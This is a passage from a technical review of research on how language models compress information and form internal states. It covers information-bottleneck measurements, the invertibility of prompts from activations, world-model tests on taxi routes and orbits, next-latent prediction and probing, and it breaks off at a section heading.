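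They explained the difference between tanh and ReLU networks with a single hidden neuron that receives a normally distributed number x and outputs tanh(wx). When the weight w is small, all the outputs lie near zero and occupy few bins. As w grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When w is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so the outputs fall mostly into two bins and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. With ReLU, half the outputs are zero and the other half keep spreading out as w grows, so the measured information keeps rising. A tanh network whose weights grow during training will therefore appear to compress.

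Saxe and colleagues found similar compression when they trained networks on all the data at once, which rules out random batches as the main cause. They also found that some networks generalised without compressing and others compressed without generalising.

The bins are only part of the measurement, and the network doesn't use them in its computation. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a tanh network with almost any weights gives each of the 4,096 patterns a different activation, so the true mutual information between input and layer is 12 bits throughout training. When they narrowed the bins, the measured curves flattened out at 12 bits.

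The wider bins had detected clustering, in which inputs from the same class moved closer together until they shared bins. Goldfeld and colleagues also trained networks with a little random noise added to every neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and able to change. On handwritten digits, moderate noise hardly affected accuracy. Information about the input fell during training in some of the noisy networks but not in others, and its changes always followed the degree of clustering.

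In one experiment, Saxe and colleagues gave a network some inputs that mattered for the task and others that did not. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs fell, even though its total information about the input rose. This happened while the network was learning the task, with no separate compression phase. Measuring only total information can therefore miss the selective forgetting that abstraction requires.

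### Measuring compression in language models

Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in large language models. Binning every neuron would take too much memory, so they used a coarser estimate. They scale each activation vector to length 1, compare it with 100 random directions, and convert the similarities into 100 probabilities that sum to 1. Averaging these probabilities over all tokens gives a distribution whose entropy, H(Z), measures how widely a layer's vectors spread. They then repeat the calculation using only the vectors for one token, such as "bus", and do this for every token in turn. The information that the vectors Z carry about the current token X is

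I(X; Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) · H(Z | x)

I(X; Z) is high when the vectors for "bus" point in similar directions and those for other tokens point elsewhere. Grouping the vectors by the following token instead gives I(Y; Z), the information about what comes next. Ideally, X would be the whole preceding context, but almost every long context occurs only once, so Conklin and colleagues use only the last one to four tokens as X and the same number of following tokens as Y.

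They applied this to OLMo2, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, using 10,000 web texts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, both kinds of information rose early in training. As the loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model never compressed much and slowly drifted away from the bound.

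Size alone does not explain the difference. In the Pythia family, which had about 7% as much training data, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data, and that the larger Pythia model had not trained long enough.

The "bound" in these results is the line where I(Y; Z) equals I(X; Z). Conklin and colleagues use this simplification because nobody can compute the true information bottleneck bound for natural language at this scale, and they call the ratio of I(Y; Z) to I(X; Z) "optimality". The line comes from the data processing inequality, which implies that a summary Z computed from X alone can't contain more information about Y than about X. The true bound may lie well below the line, because a bit of information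 about the past usually provides less than a bit about the future.

The inequality also doesn't strictly apply here, because X is at most the last four tokens, while the activations depend on up to 512. A vector that encoded the likely next token and nothing about the current one would lie above the line. Some of the four-token estimates crossed that line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

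Sparse data can also push the ratio towards 1, regardless of what the model has learned. If every four-token sequence occurred only once, grouping the vectors by preceding or by following tokens would leave one vector in each group, and the two information estimates would be identical even for an untrained network. Sparse data may therefore partly explain why the results are closer to the line with longer contexts.

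The one-token results are easier to interpret. During later training, the vectors reflect the current token less and the next token about as much as before. This is consistent with the model forming abstractions, but it does not show that the model keeps less information about the context overall, because information about earlier tokens may have replaced information about the current one. In the larger OLMo2 models, a smaller share of the measured information did concern the current token alone, and a larger share concerned its combination with the tokens just before it, than in the smallest model.

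Conklin and colleagues then compared open models from six families. The amounts of information differed between models, but all ended up in roughly the same region near the line. Across 47 of the models, the one-token ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. Information about the current token had a correlation of −0.38 with those scores, and information about the next token had almost no correlation (0.08).

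A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the models' ranks. Models in the same family share much of their design and training data, so the 47 models are not independent cases. The ratio did not predict how well models followed precise instructions (correlation 0.07).

The average score correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with how much information the activations contained about whether human raters had preferred a response. But the preferred responses in that data set were often the more correct ones, so a model that separates them from the rest may just be good at recognising right answers.

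### Can a model compress and still be invertible?

According to a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors, so the input may be recoverable from the activations even if training compresses it. They call transformer representations "structurally lossless". They tested 100,000 prompts, counting two final-layer vectors as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the two closest vectors were 0.62 apart. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. None of the more than 343 billion pairs per model collided.

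Their inversion algorithm uses the vectors at all positions in one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then holds the first token fixed and finds the second in the same way, and so on. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

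This is much easier than recovering a prompt from its final vector alone, because at each step the algorithm already has all the earlier tokens and uses the vector to identify only one more. The theorem implies that the final vector is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work.

The theorem and Conklin and colleagues' measurements are compatible because they concern different quantities. Suppose a network represents four equally common contexts by the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and after further training represents them by 0, 0.01, 10 and 10.01. The exact numbers identify the context both before and after, so they carry 2 bits each time. Rounded to whole numbers, they carry 2 bits before but only 1 bit after, because each close pair merges. The network has therefore compressed the contexts while remaining invertible.

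Language models do not discard information about their input as measured by the exact mutual information between the prompt and the final vector, but the information recoverable from a coarse reading of that vector, such as one based on 100 random directions, can fall.

Injectivity, the property of giving different inputs different outputs, also does not show whether a network has learned abstractions, because the theorem holds even for a transformer with random, untrained weights. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find a property of the prompt, the final vector still contains the information. They are right, but it also follows that a property's presence in that vector is not a discovery, and the important question is how easily an observer can extract it.

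### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information relative to an observer with limited abilities. In their example, an intercepted coded message contains full information about the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, but someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it.

Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer can use. The usable information that X provides about Y is

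I_V(X → Y) = (lowest loss on Y without X) − (lowest loss on Y with X)

where both minimums are over the rules in V. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions, it works out to the variance of the target times R², the measure of fit in the belief-state experiments. A successful linear probe therefore shows that the information is available to a very simple observer, which is a much stronger claim than that the activations contain it.

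Computation can't add Shannon information about the input, but it can make existing information usable. For example, two random bits determine whether they differ, but an observer who can only use a weighted sum of them can do no better than even odds at predicting this, so the usable information is 0 bits. If a network layer first computes whether the bits differ and stores the result, the same observer has 1 bit of usable information. A transformer's layers can therefore abstract by making relevant distinctions easy for later layers to use and leaving the others hard to decode.

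*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) shows how large the gap between present and usable information can be. Badger trained small language models, froze them, and then trained a second network to reconstruct the whole input from the final vector. With 512-token inputs, the second network recovered 5.0% of the tokens from a trained transformer and 4.7% from an untrained one.

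The vectors were wide enough to hold far more. Badger also trained autoencoders, networks whose only task is to reproduce their input from a single vector. A transformer autoencoder recovered 43% of the tokens in 512-token inputs and 95% in 256-token inputs. When Badger froze the 512-token autoencoder and trained a new decoder for it, the new decoder recovered only 33.5%. The method therefore somewhat underestimates what a vector contains, but by far too little to explain the result for language models.

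The final vector almost surely identifies the prompt, but a decoder about the size of the language model, trained within roughly a day on one modern graphics processor, recovers hardly any of the prompt word for word. A more powerful decoder might do better. Exact recovery is also a demanding test, since a decoder could recover the topic of a passage and the grammar of its last sentence without recovering the 37th word. And a low score doesn't mean the transformer has lost the text, because its attention can still use the vectors at earlier positions.

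Resistance to noise is another measure of how usable information is. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that the vectors representing different prompts stay distinct if each moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, rounding the activations to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in the deeper layers. In longer contexts, the hardest pairs to separate were also closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differed. Later layers probably can't rely on a distinction that a small disturbance can erase, even though the exact vector still contains it.

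### Common and rare facts

When a prompt mentions a person's name, the name may be recoverable from the model's activations. But if the next token is the person's birthplace, the model has to supply it from its weights, which can hold only a few bits per parameter. A model may therefore keep everything in the prompt and still lack the fact it needs to predict the next token.

Pan and colleagues describe the trade-off with a function from algorithmic information theory, the Kolmogorov structure function. For a data set X and a limit c on the size of the model, it is

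h(c) = min { −log₂ P(X) : K(P) ≤ c }

K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the model's probabilities P, so h(c) is the length of the shortest code for the data that any model within the limit can achieve. The order of learning described earlier, from grammar to common facts to rarer facts, is based on this function.

To derive a learning curve from this idea, Pan and colleagues assume that each sentence combines a fact with a grammatical form. The grammar has a fixed number of parameters. The stock of facts keeps growing, and facts that have already appeared often are more likely to appear again, so a few are very common and most are rare. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they show that the avoidable loss after N sentences is at most of the order of

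A/N^(1−d) + B/N

A and B are constants for facts and grammar, and d, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly new facts appear. If d is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in data divides the grammar term by 100 but the fact term by only 10. The model soon learns grammar almost completely, and rare facts account for most of the remaining avoidable loss.

Pan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on biographies of invented people and divided the facts into four groups by frequency. In the smallest models, only the loss on the most common group fell. In larger models, that loss reached its floor and the loss on the next group began to fall. The minimum frequency needed to learn a fact was lower for larger models, and small models failed on rarer facts even after training long enough for those facts to appear many times.

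A model below the threshold treats some contexts as the same when a perfect predictor would distinguish them. For example, it may treat two rarely mentioned people alike and guess a plausible birthplace for each, and this raises the average loss only slightly. The invented biographies isolate this effect well, but real facts are connected. A model may be able to infer a rare fact from a surname, a language or a neighbouring fact, so the threshold is probably less sharp in ordinary text.

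### Comparison with human categories

People also group different things into one category, as when they call both robins and penguins birds. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared such categories with the embeddings of more than 40 models. The human data came from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated 1,049 items in 34 categories.

For each model, they grouped the items by the similarity of their vectors, using as many groups as there were human categories. They then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. At the best layer, the models averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters that learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Older word vectors, computed from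 which words occur near each other, came close to modern language models. Broad categories are therefore easy to learn from text, and finding them in a large model is weak evidence of deeper abstraction.

In the open model OLMo-7B, most of the agreement appeared within the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. After that, agreement improved slowly, while the layer where it was highest moved from the 29th to the 23rd.

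The models matched human judgments much less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was closer than the vector for "penguin" to the vector for "bird". For most models that predict the next token, the rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.15 in the input embeddings, compared with 0.38 for BERT. The researchers interpret this as a loss of fine distinctions. But the vectors may encode typicality in a way that their overall similarity doesn't reveal. A model can also predict the right text about robins and birds without placing their vectors close together.

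Their other main conclusion is that models compress more aggressively than people. Their score for a grouping is the number of bits needed to name an item's group plus the average squared distance between the items' vectors and the centre of their group, so lower is better. The groups derived from the models consistently scored lower than the human categories. This comparison favours the models almost by design, because the grouping algorithm, k-means, is designed to reduce these distances, while the people who sorted items into categories such as birds and furniture in the 1970s were not trying to minimise distances in a language model's embedding space.

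The score also has no prediction target, unlike the information bottleneck, so it doesn't measure whether a lost distinction was relevant. This may be why it did not correlate significantly (−0.20) with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, whereas Conklin and colleagues' ratio, which includes what comes next, was related to benchmark performance.

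## Whether the learned state is coherent, and how training might improve it

Similar vectors are only indirect evidence that a model treats two contexts alike. Researchers can test this more directly by continuing both contexts and comparing the model's predictions. Two contexts should allow the same continuations if they lead to the same state, and should differ in at least one continuation if they lead to different states. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the states of the smallest deterministic machine for a language meet both requirements. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned them into tests of trained models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

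The tests have to cover many future tokens, because a model that doesn't track the state can still do well on next-token tests. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and may choose any column that isn't full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board. Two different boards may allow the same moves until a column fills up, hundreds of moves later.

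In the merging test, which Vafa and colleagues call sequence compression, they take two histories that end in the same state. They sample 30 continuations from the model after the first history, using only tokens the model gives a probability above 1%. The model passes only if every one of those tokens also has a probability above 1% after the second history.

The distinction test uses pairs of histories that end in different states, and the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that correctly distinguish the states.

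Both tests ask only which continuations are allowed, so they are less demanding than the definition of causal states, which also requires equal probabilities.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. One set of routes used shortest paths, another used shortest paths after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

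Between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were legal, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the true shortest path. A linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time in all three models. The models scored much lower on the new tests, except for the random-walk model on distinction.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Merging | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
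|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route made an illegal turn. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers over other streets. As a control, they corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random slips in otherwise correct directions don't fully explain the model's errors.

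Detours exposed a practical weakness in the shortest-path model. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74% with three quarters replaced.

The team also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer, but scored only 0.21 on merging, a test that a model failed if it judged any of five further statements differently after two equivalent sets of clues. If its errors were independent, inconsistency on 27% of statements would produce that score. Likewise, the random-walk taxi model could score 0.50 with only 2.3% of its continuations failing. These scores measure how often a model is perfectly consistent over many trials, so a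 low score can come from a state that is mostly right.

### Data, size and getting lost

The training data made a large difference. A forced wrong turn produces a history that shortest-path data never contain, so the training loss doesn't directly constrain the model's predictions there. Random walks cover many more ways of reaching each intersection. The result was similar in Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games had a merging score of 0.98 and one trained on championship games had a score of 0.00.

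Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the taxi models' activations and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model. They averaged the activations at each intersection to get a direction representing it. In the random-walk model, these directions let them identify 99.6% of intersections at least nine times out of ten on new rides, compared with 12.7% in the shortest-path model.

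The random-walk model's activations also encoded the streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for one intersection, fed the model a legal move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. According to them, the model represents the map accurately but sometimes fails to track its current position.

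The 4,516 intersection directions mostly lie in a space of 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, noise can make another intersection's signal stronger than it, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the true one. This happens most on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such positions make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the positions in the map-drawing test, where origin and destination were typically 32 moves apart instead of 9.

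They also disputed what the merging test measures. In all 146 pairs of histories they inspected, the activations identified the correct shared intersection at the end of both histories, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the histories fixed lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167. The failures therefore arose later in the ride, and their frequency depended on how difficult the remaining route was.

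This is strong evidence that the distorted map does not show what the model stores, but the model's failure remains. A model whose predictions depended only on the current intersection and the destination would give the same predictions after both histories, however long the rest of the ride. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the merging score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, still well below 1. The model has merged histories well enough for a probe to identify the intersection, but the route taken still affects later predictions.

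A larger model did not do better. Beckmann and colleagues compared the random-walk model, whose residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, with a smaller model whose residual stream has 384. The two had nearly the same merging score, and the smaller model completed more routes with adversarial detours (77.5% against 63.1%). More training seems to help somewhat. Teoh and colleagues trained a standard transformer on the random walks for six passes instead of one, and it scored 0.65 on merging.

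The form of the training task can matter more than model size or the amount of training. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026), small transformers learned every transition they had seen in an artificial world but recovered under 1% of the inverse transitions held back from training. Increasing the model from 0.33 million to 5.6 million parameters, enlarging the world, and training for longer made no difference. A model trained on the same paths to compose transitions recovered 97%. These models are tiny, so the experiment is only weak evidence about language models of modern scale.

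### The inductive-bias probe

A model's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate one way rather than another when the data allow both. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this tendency to test whether a model has learned a state. If a model has learned in pretraining to organise histories by their state, it should extrapolate by state when it learns a new task from a few examples.

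When there are finitely many states, the probe works as follows. The researchers assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 histories labelled by their states. They then collect the copy's predictions for other histories, and repeat the procedure with 100 such data sets. If m(x) is the prediction for history x, the two scores are

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | same state)

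distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | different states)

averaged over the data sets and rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that gave every history the same label would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish any.

One test used a walker who steps left, steps right or stays put on a line of five positions. All the models always predicted legal moves. A transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the recurrent and state-space models did better than the transformer, which fits the argument that training pushes harder toward a good state when a model must update its state from the old state alone.

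The low scores partly reflect a coarser grouping of states by their legal moves. In the middle three positions, the walker has the same legal moves, each equally likely, so merging those positions doesn't hurt next-token prediction, and a transformer can recover the difference later by looking back at earlier tokens. Vafa and colleagues found that models' extrapolations were more similar for pairs of states with the same legal moves than for pairs with different ones. The transformer's distinction score was 0.63 for the first kind of pair and 0.71 for the second, so the coarser grouping explains only some of its errors.

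The taxi model shows that a coarse grouping can coexist with a finer state. Beckmann and colleagues found that its activations represent intersections with the same legal turns in similar directions, but a probe can still tell those intersections apart. The grouping appeared early in training, before the model could reliably identify individual intersections. If the model confuses two intersections in the same group, it still chooses a legal turn. A model with similarly arranged activations might extrapolate along the coarse grouping after 100 examples, even though it has the finer information.

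The probe's scores also don't always match how useful pretraining was. In Othello, an untrained transformer scored about as well as a pretrained one for respecting the state of the board, and better for distinguishing it (0.84 against 0.62). But when both learned to judge which colour had more discs, the pretrained model reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. The pretrained model had evidently learned something about the board that the two scores didn't measure.

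### Orbits without Newton's law

For the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on sequences of planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. The model's predictions for unseen solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the planets' masses and their relative positions and velocities. The team fine-tuned copies of the model on small data sets in which each label was a linear function of this state. They then compared the copies with a predictor that received the state directly. The copies often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

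They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The predictions were poor. They used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to find one that fit the model's predicted force strengths. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was applied to predictions made from the true state.

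This is good evidence that the model did not organise its predictions around force in a way that a new task could easily use. But the model may still have had a sufficient state for the task it was trained on. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so each planet followed an ellipse, and a state that records the ellipse and the planet's position and speed along it is enough to predict every later position. The sun is so much heavier than the planets that a planet's own mass hardly affects its path. An ideal predictor could therefore drop that mass with almost no loss, even though Newton's formula for the force requires it.

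Vafa and colleagues dealt with part of this objection. In the force-strength experiment, they gave the model two correct values from each test sequence, which would reveal a constant factor such as the mass. They also repeated the probe with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the results were still poor. But for short time steps, the acceleration can be calculated from successive positions, so an accurate predictor already has nearly all the information needed to find the force per unit of mass. The probe therefore failed for lack of usable information, since the model does not represent this quantity in a form that fine-tuning recovers.

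*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to how coordinates were turned into tokens. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own randomly initialized vector, so neighbouring positions had unrelated vectors at the start of training. After training, a linear readout of the coordinates from these vectors reached an R² of only about 0.86, too inaccurate for calculating distances well.

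Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that small prediction errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the shape, and the R² for force rose to about 0.999.

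The version with the longer context predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. Better prediction therefore favoured Kepler's description of the orbit over Newton's explanation. Kepler's description is a good abstraction for this data, but it would not help predict the path of a rocket that fires its engine. Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation, with the same central mass throughout, and tested their model with linear probes, not the inductive-bias probe. They showed that the choice of inputs affects which quantities can be read from the model, but not that the model would apply Newton's law to a new task.

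### Next-latent prediction

In all these experiments, the transformer could look back at earlier tokens instead of keeping its state up to date. In November 2025, Teoh and colleagues introduced next-latent prediction, which adds a training task that the transformer cannot perform well without a good state.

Let h be the transformer's final vector at one position and h′ its final vector at the next. A small additional network f receives h and the token that comes next, x, and tries to predict h′. It has no access to the rest of the text. Training minimises

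token loss + a · distance(f(h, x), h′) + b · D(q(h′) ‖ q(f(h, x)))

where q(h) is the next-token distribution computed from a vector h, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a and b are fixed weights. The second term asks f to predict the next vector. The third asks the predicted vector to give the same next-token odds as the real one.

Training uses the error in predicting h′ to update both f and the way the transformer computes h, so h comes to contain the information that f uses to predict h′. Training treats h′ as a fixed target because the network could otherwise reduce the error by moving h′ towards the prediction. Teoh and colleagues also feed f its own output to predict up to d steps ahead, which gives more training signal. After training, the transformer can generate text without f.

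In the language that contains only ACA and BCB, ordinary training lets a transformer give "A" and "B" the same final vector. With next-latent prediction, f would then receive that same vector and the token C in both cases, so it would predict the same vector for "AC" and "BC". But the vectors for "AC" and "BC" must differ, because "AC" is followed by A and "BC" by B. The loss can therefore reach its minimum only if "A" and "B" have different vectors too.

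Teoh and colleagues prove this in general. If the next-token probabilities are exactly right and f predicts every next vector exactly, then h determines the probabilities of whole continuations, because one can compute the next-token probabilities from h, draw a token, use f to get the next vector, and repeat to the end of the text. This makes h a belief state, their term for any summary that is sufficient to predict the entire future.

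They describe training as converging towards these states, but the theorem applies only at a perfect optimum. It also guarantees that the states are sufficient, but not that they are minimal. A vector that stored the entire past would satisfy both conditions, since a powerful enough f could add each new token to the record. Any pressure to merge histories must come from the limited size of f or from the course of training, so the evidence for it is experimental.

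On the taxi data, they compared ordinary training with next-latent prediction and with two methods that predict several tokens at once. All three alternatives looked eight steps ahead. In the table, "effective dimensions" measures how many directions the final vectors spread over. The last column gives the share of routes that were valid when random legal turns replaced 75% of the model's choices.

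| Training | Valid routes | Merging | Effective dimensions | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several tokens, separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Several tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| Next latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, next-latent prediction had the best merging score, but it improved only slightly on ordinary training, from 0.523 to 0.556. It had a clearer effect on how accurately a probe could find which intersection each street leads to, which rose from 81.9% to 94.8%. A model needs exactly this information to predict the next state after a given move. Predicting several tokens separately did as well as next-latent prediction on detours and used nearly as few dimensions, but it didn't improve merging at all. A low number of dimensions is therefore poor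 evidence that a model merges the right histories.

The gains were larger on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With ordinary training, the model solved 33.1% of the puzzles. With one step of lookahead, next-latent prediction raised this to 54.8% and separate token prediction raised it to 39.2%. With eight steps, the two methods were nearly equal, at 58.7% and 57.3%.

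The extra network, f, can also track a state for longer than the transformer it was trained with. Teoh and colleagues used a task that requires tracking the arrangement of five objects through a sequence of 12 permutations. On sequences of 36, a two-layer transformer failed, but f, running alone after the first token, was more than 95% accurate.

The benefit is much less clear for ordinary text. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, next-latent prediction looking two steps ahead raised average accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.82% to 59.21%, though accuracy fell on some of them. Perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, rose from 10.52 to 10.88. That adds about 0.05 bits per token to the code length, so the model trained with the extra objective, which encourages a sufficient state, compressed text slightly worse.

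The small network can draft several tokens, which the transformer then checks together, making generation up to 3.3 times as fast. On Wikipedia text, the transformer accepted an average of 4.59 drafted tokens at a time, although training covered only two steps ahead. The learned updates therefore remain fairly accurate over several tokens of real text.

When the true state is known, researchers can train a model to predict it directly. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained models to predict the state of a Rubik's Cube. This made the state easier to read from the activations and to change by editing them. The models then gained more from reinforcement learning, especially on harder positions. Nobody can supply such labels for ordinary text, so methods that use the network's own vectors as targets are attractive.

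### Predicting backwards from the end

The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues uses only tokens as prediction targets. One encoder reads the start of a text from left to right, and another reads the end from right to left. From the two resulting vectors, the model predicts the token that follows the start and the token that precedes the end. The model is trained on all possible pairs of start and end, including those with an empty end.

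The backward prediction forces the forward vector to hold information about the whole future. Given the start "A" and an empty end, the model must predict the last letter of ACA. The backward encoder has read nothing, so the information must come from the forward vector, which therefore has to differ between "A" and "B". In the general proof, the model reconstructs a continuation from its last token to its first, predicting each token from the fixed forward vector and the part of the ending it has already produced.

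Hu and colleagues tested the design on star graphs, in which d paths lead out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of connections and has to give the path from the centre to a named goal. Only the first step is difficult, because every later node has a single way onward. During ordinary training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes, so it quickly learns to follow whichever path it is on. It then chooses the first step at random and succeeds with probability 1/d. Hu and colleagues prove that once a model has perfected this shortcut, finding the right first step is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), which is known to be difficult for gradient descent.

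The Belief State Transformer solved graphs of all three sizes tested, but fell back to guessing when either the backward encoder or the backward prediction was removed. Teoh and colleagues used a harder version of the task, with a fixed set of 200,000 training examples and a wider range of node labels. On this version, the Belief State Transformer began to fail on graphs with seven paths, while next-latent prediction stayed close to 100% accuracy.

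The number of start-end pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so the method takes a lot of compute. In a test on web text, even with a tenth of the pairs, it trained less than a third as fast as one-step next-latent prediction. Like the theorem for next-latent prediction, the method's proof does not require the forward vector to discard anything.

### Leaving out what cannot be predicted

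Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in the 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that models should predict in representation space. In his joint-embedding design, one encoder processes the context, another processes the target, and a predictor estimates the target's vector from the context's. Because the model never has to reproduce the target itself, the target's encoder can leave out details that can't be predicted from any context.

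Random keys account for nearly all of a next-token model's loss on the network program's log. A joint-embedding model is appealing here because it doesn't have to predict a key that its target encoder omits. Next-latent prediction keeps the token loss, so the model is still trained to predict the keys, but f receives each new token as input and never has to predict a key's digits.

Details that are hard to predict can still matter for predicting what follows. In a log, the word that reports success or failure may be hard to predict from earlier lines, but it determines the next line. An encoder that drops whatever is hard to predict could drop that word too, unless another part of the training objective preserves it.

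In *LLM-JEPA* (2025), Hai Huang, LeCun and Randall Balestriero added a joint-embedding objective to the token loss used to train language models. As Teoh and colleagues describe it, the method reduces the distance between the embeddings of a text and its matching code, so it depends on curated pairs. Huang and colleagues reported higher accuracy than ordinary training on tasks such as turning descriptions into regular expressions or database queries. Because people had already written the same content in two forms for the training data, these gains do not show that the method would find the relevant distinctions in ordinary text.

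The main danger of predicting representations is collapse. If the encoder gives every input the same vector, the next vector is perfectly predictable but contains no information about the text. Hong proves that a language model in this state has zero latent loss, but its token loss can be no lower than that of a model that uses only token frequencies. For the endless sequence 00110011…, a constant state has a latent loss of zero and a token loss of 1 bit, while a model that tracks its position in the cycle has zero token loss.

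Designers of joint-embedding systems guard against collapse, where every input gets the same vector, by holding the target fixed during each update or by penalising vectors that vary too little. In next-latent prediction, the token loss already rules out a constant state, but Teoh and colleagues still got better results when they held the target fixed.

Even without collapse, the size of the latent loss is hard to interpret. Teoh and colleagues sometimes saw it increase during training. Shrinking every vector to a tenth of its length and adjusting the output matrix to match divides the squared latent error by 100 without changing any prediction. A falling latent loss can therefore mean that the states have become more coherent or only that they have become smaller, and a separate test of the model's predictions is needed to tell which.

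## Whether the model uses what can be read from it

When a probe decodes a property from a model's activations, the model may still make no use of it. Three claims have to be kept apart:

1. A probe can decode the property from the activations.
2. Changing the property in the activations changes the output to match.
3. The model normally computes its output through that part of the activations.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes a number x, computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

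0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

For an input of 3, the hidden values are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. A probe on h₁ recovers the input perfectly, including on new data. But the output gives h₁ a weight of zero, so replacing it with 100 doesn't change the output. The value of h₂ is always 0, so a probe on it can't recover the input, but setting it to 1 raises the output by 2. Only h₃ satisfies all three claims.

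The argument that pretraining produces abstraction depends on the third claim. That claim is the hardest to test because it concerns what the model does when nobody interferes with it.

### Checks on probes

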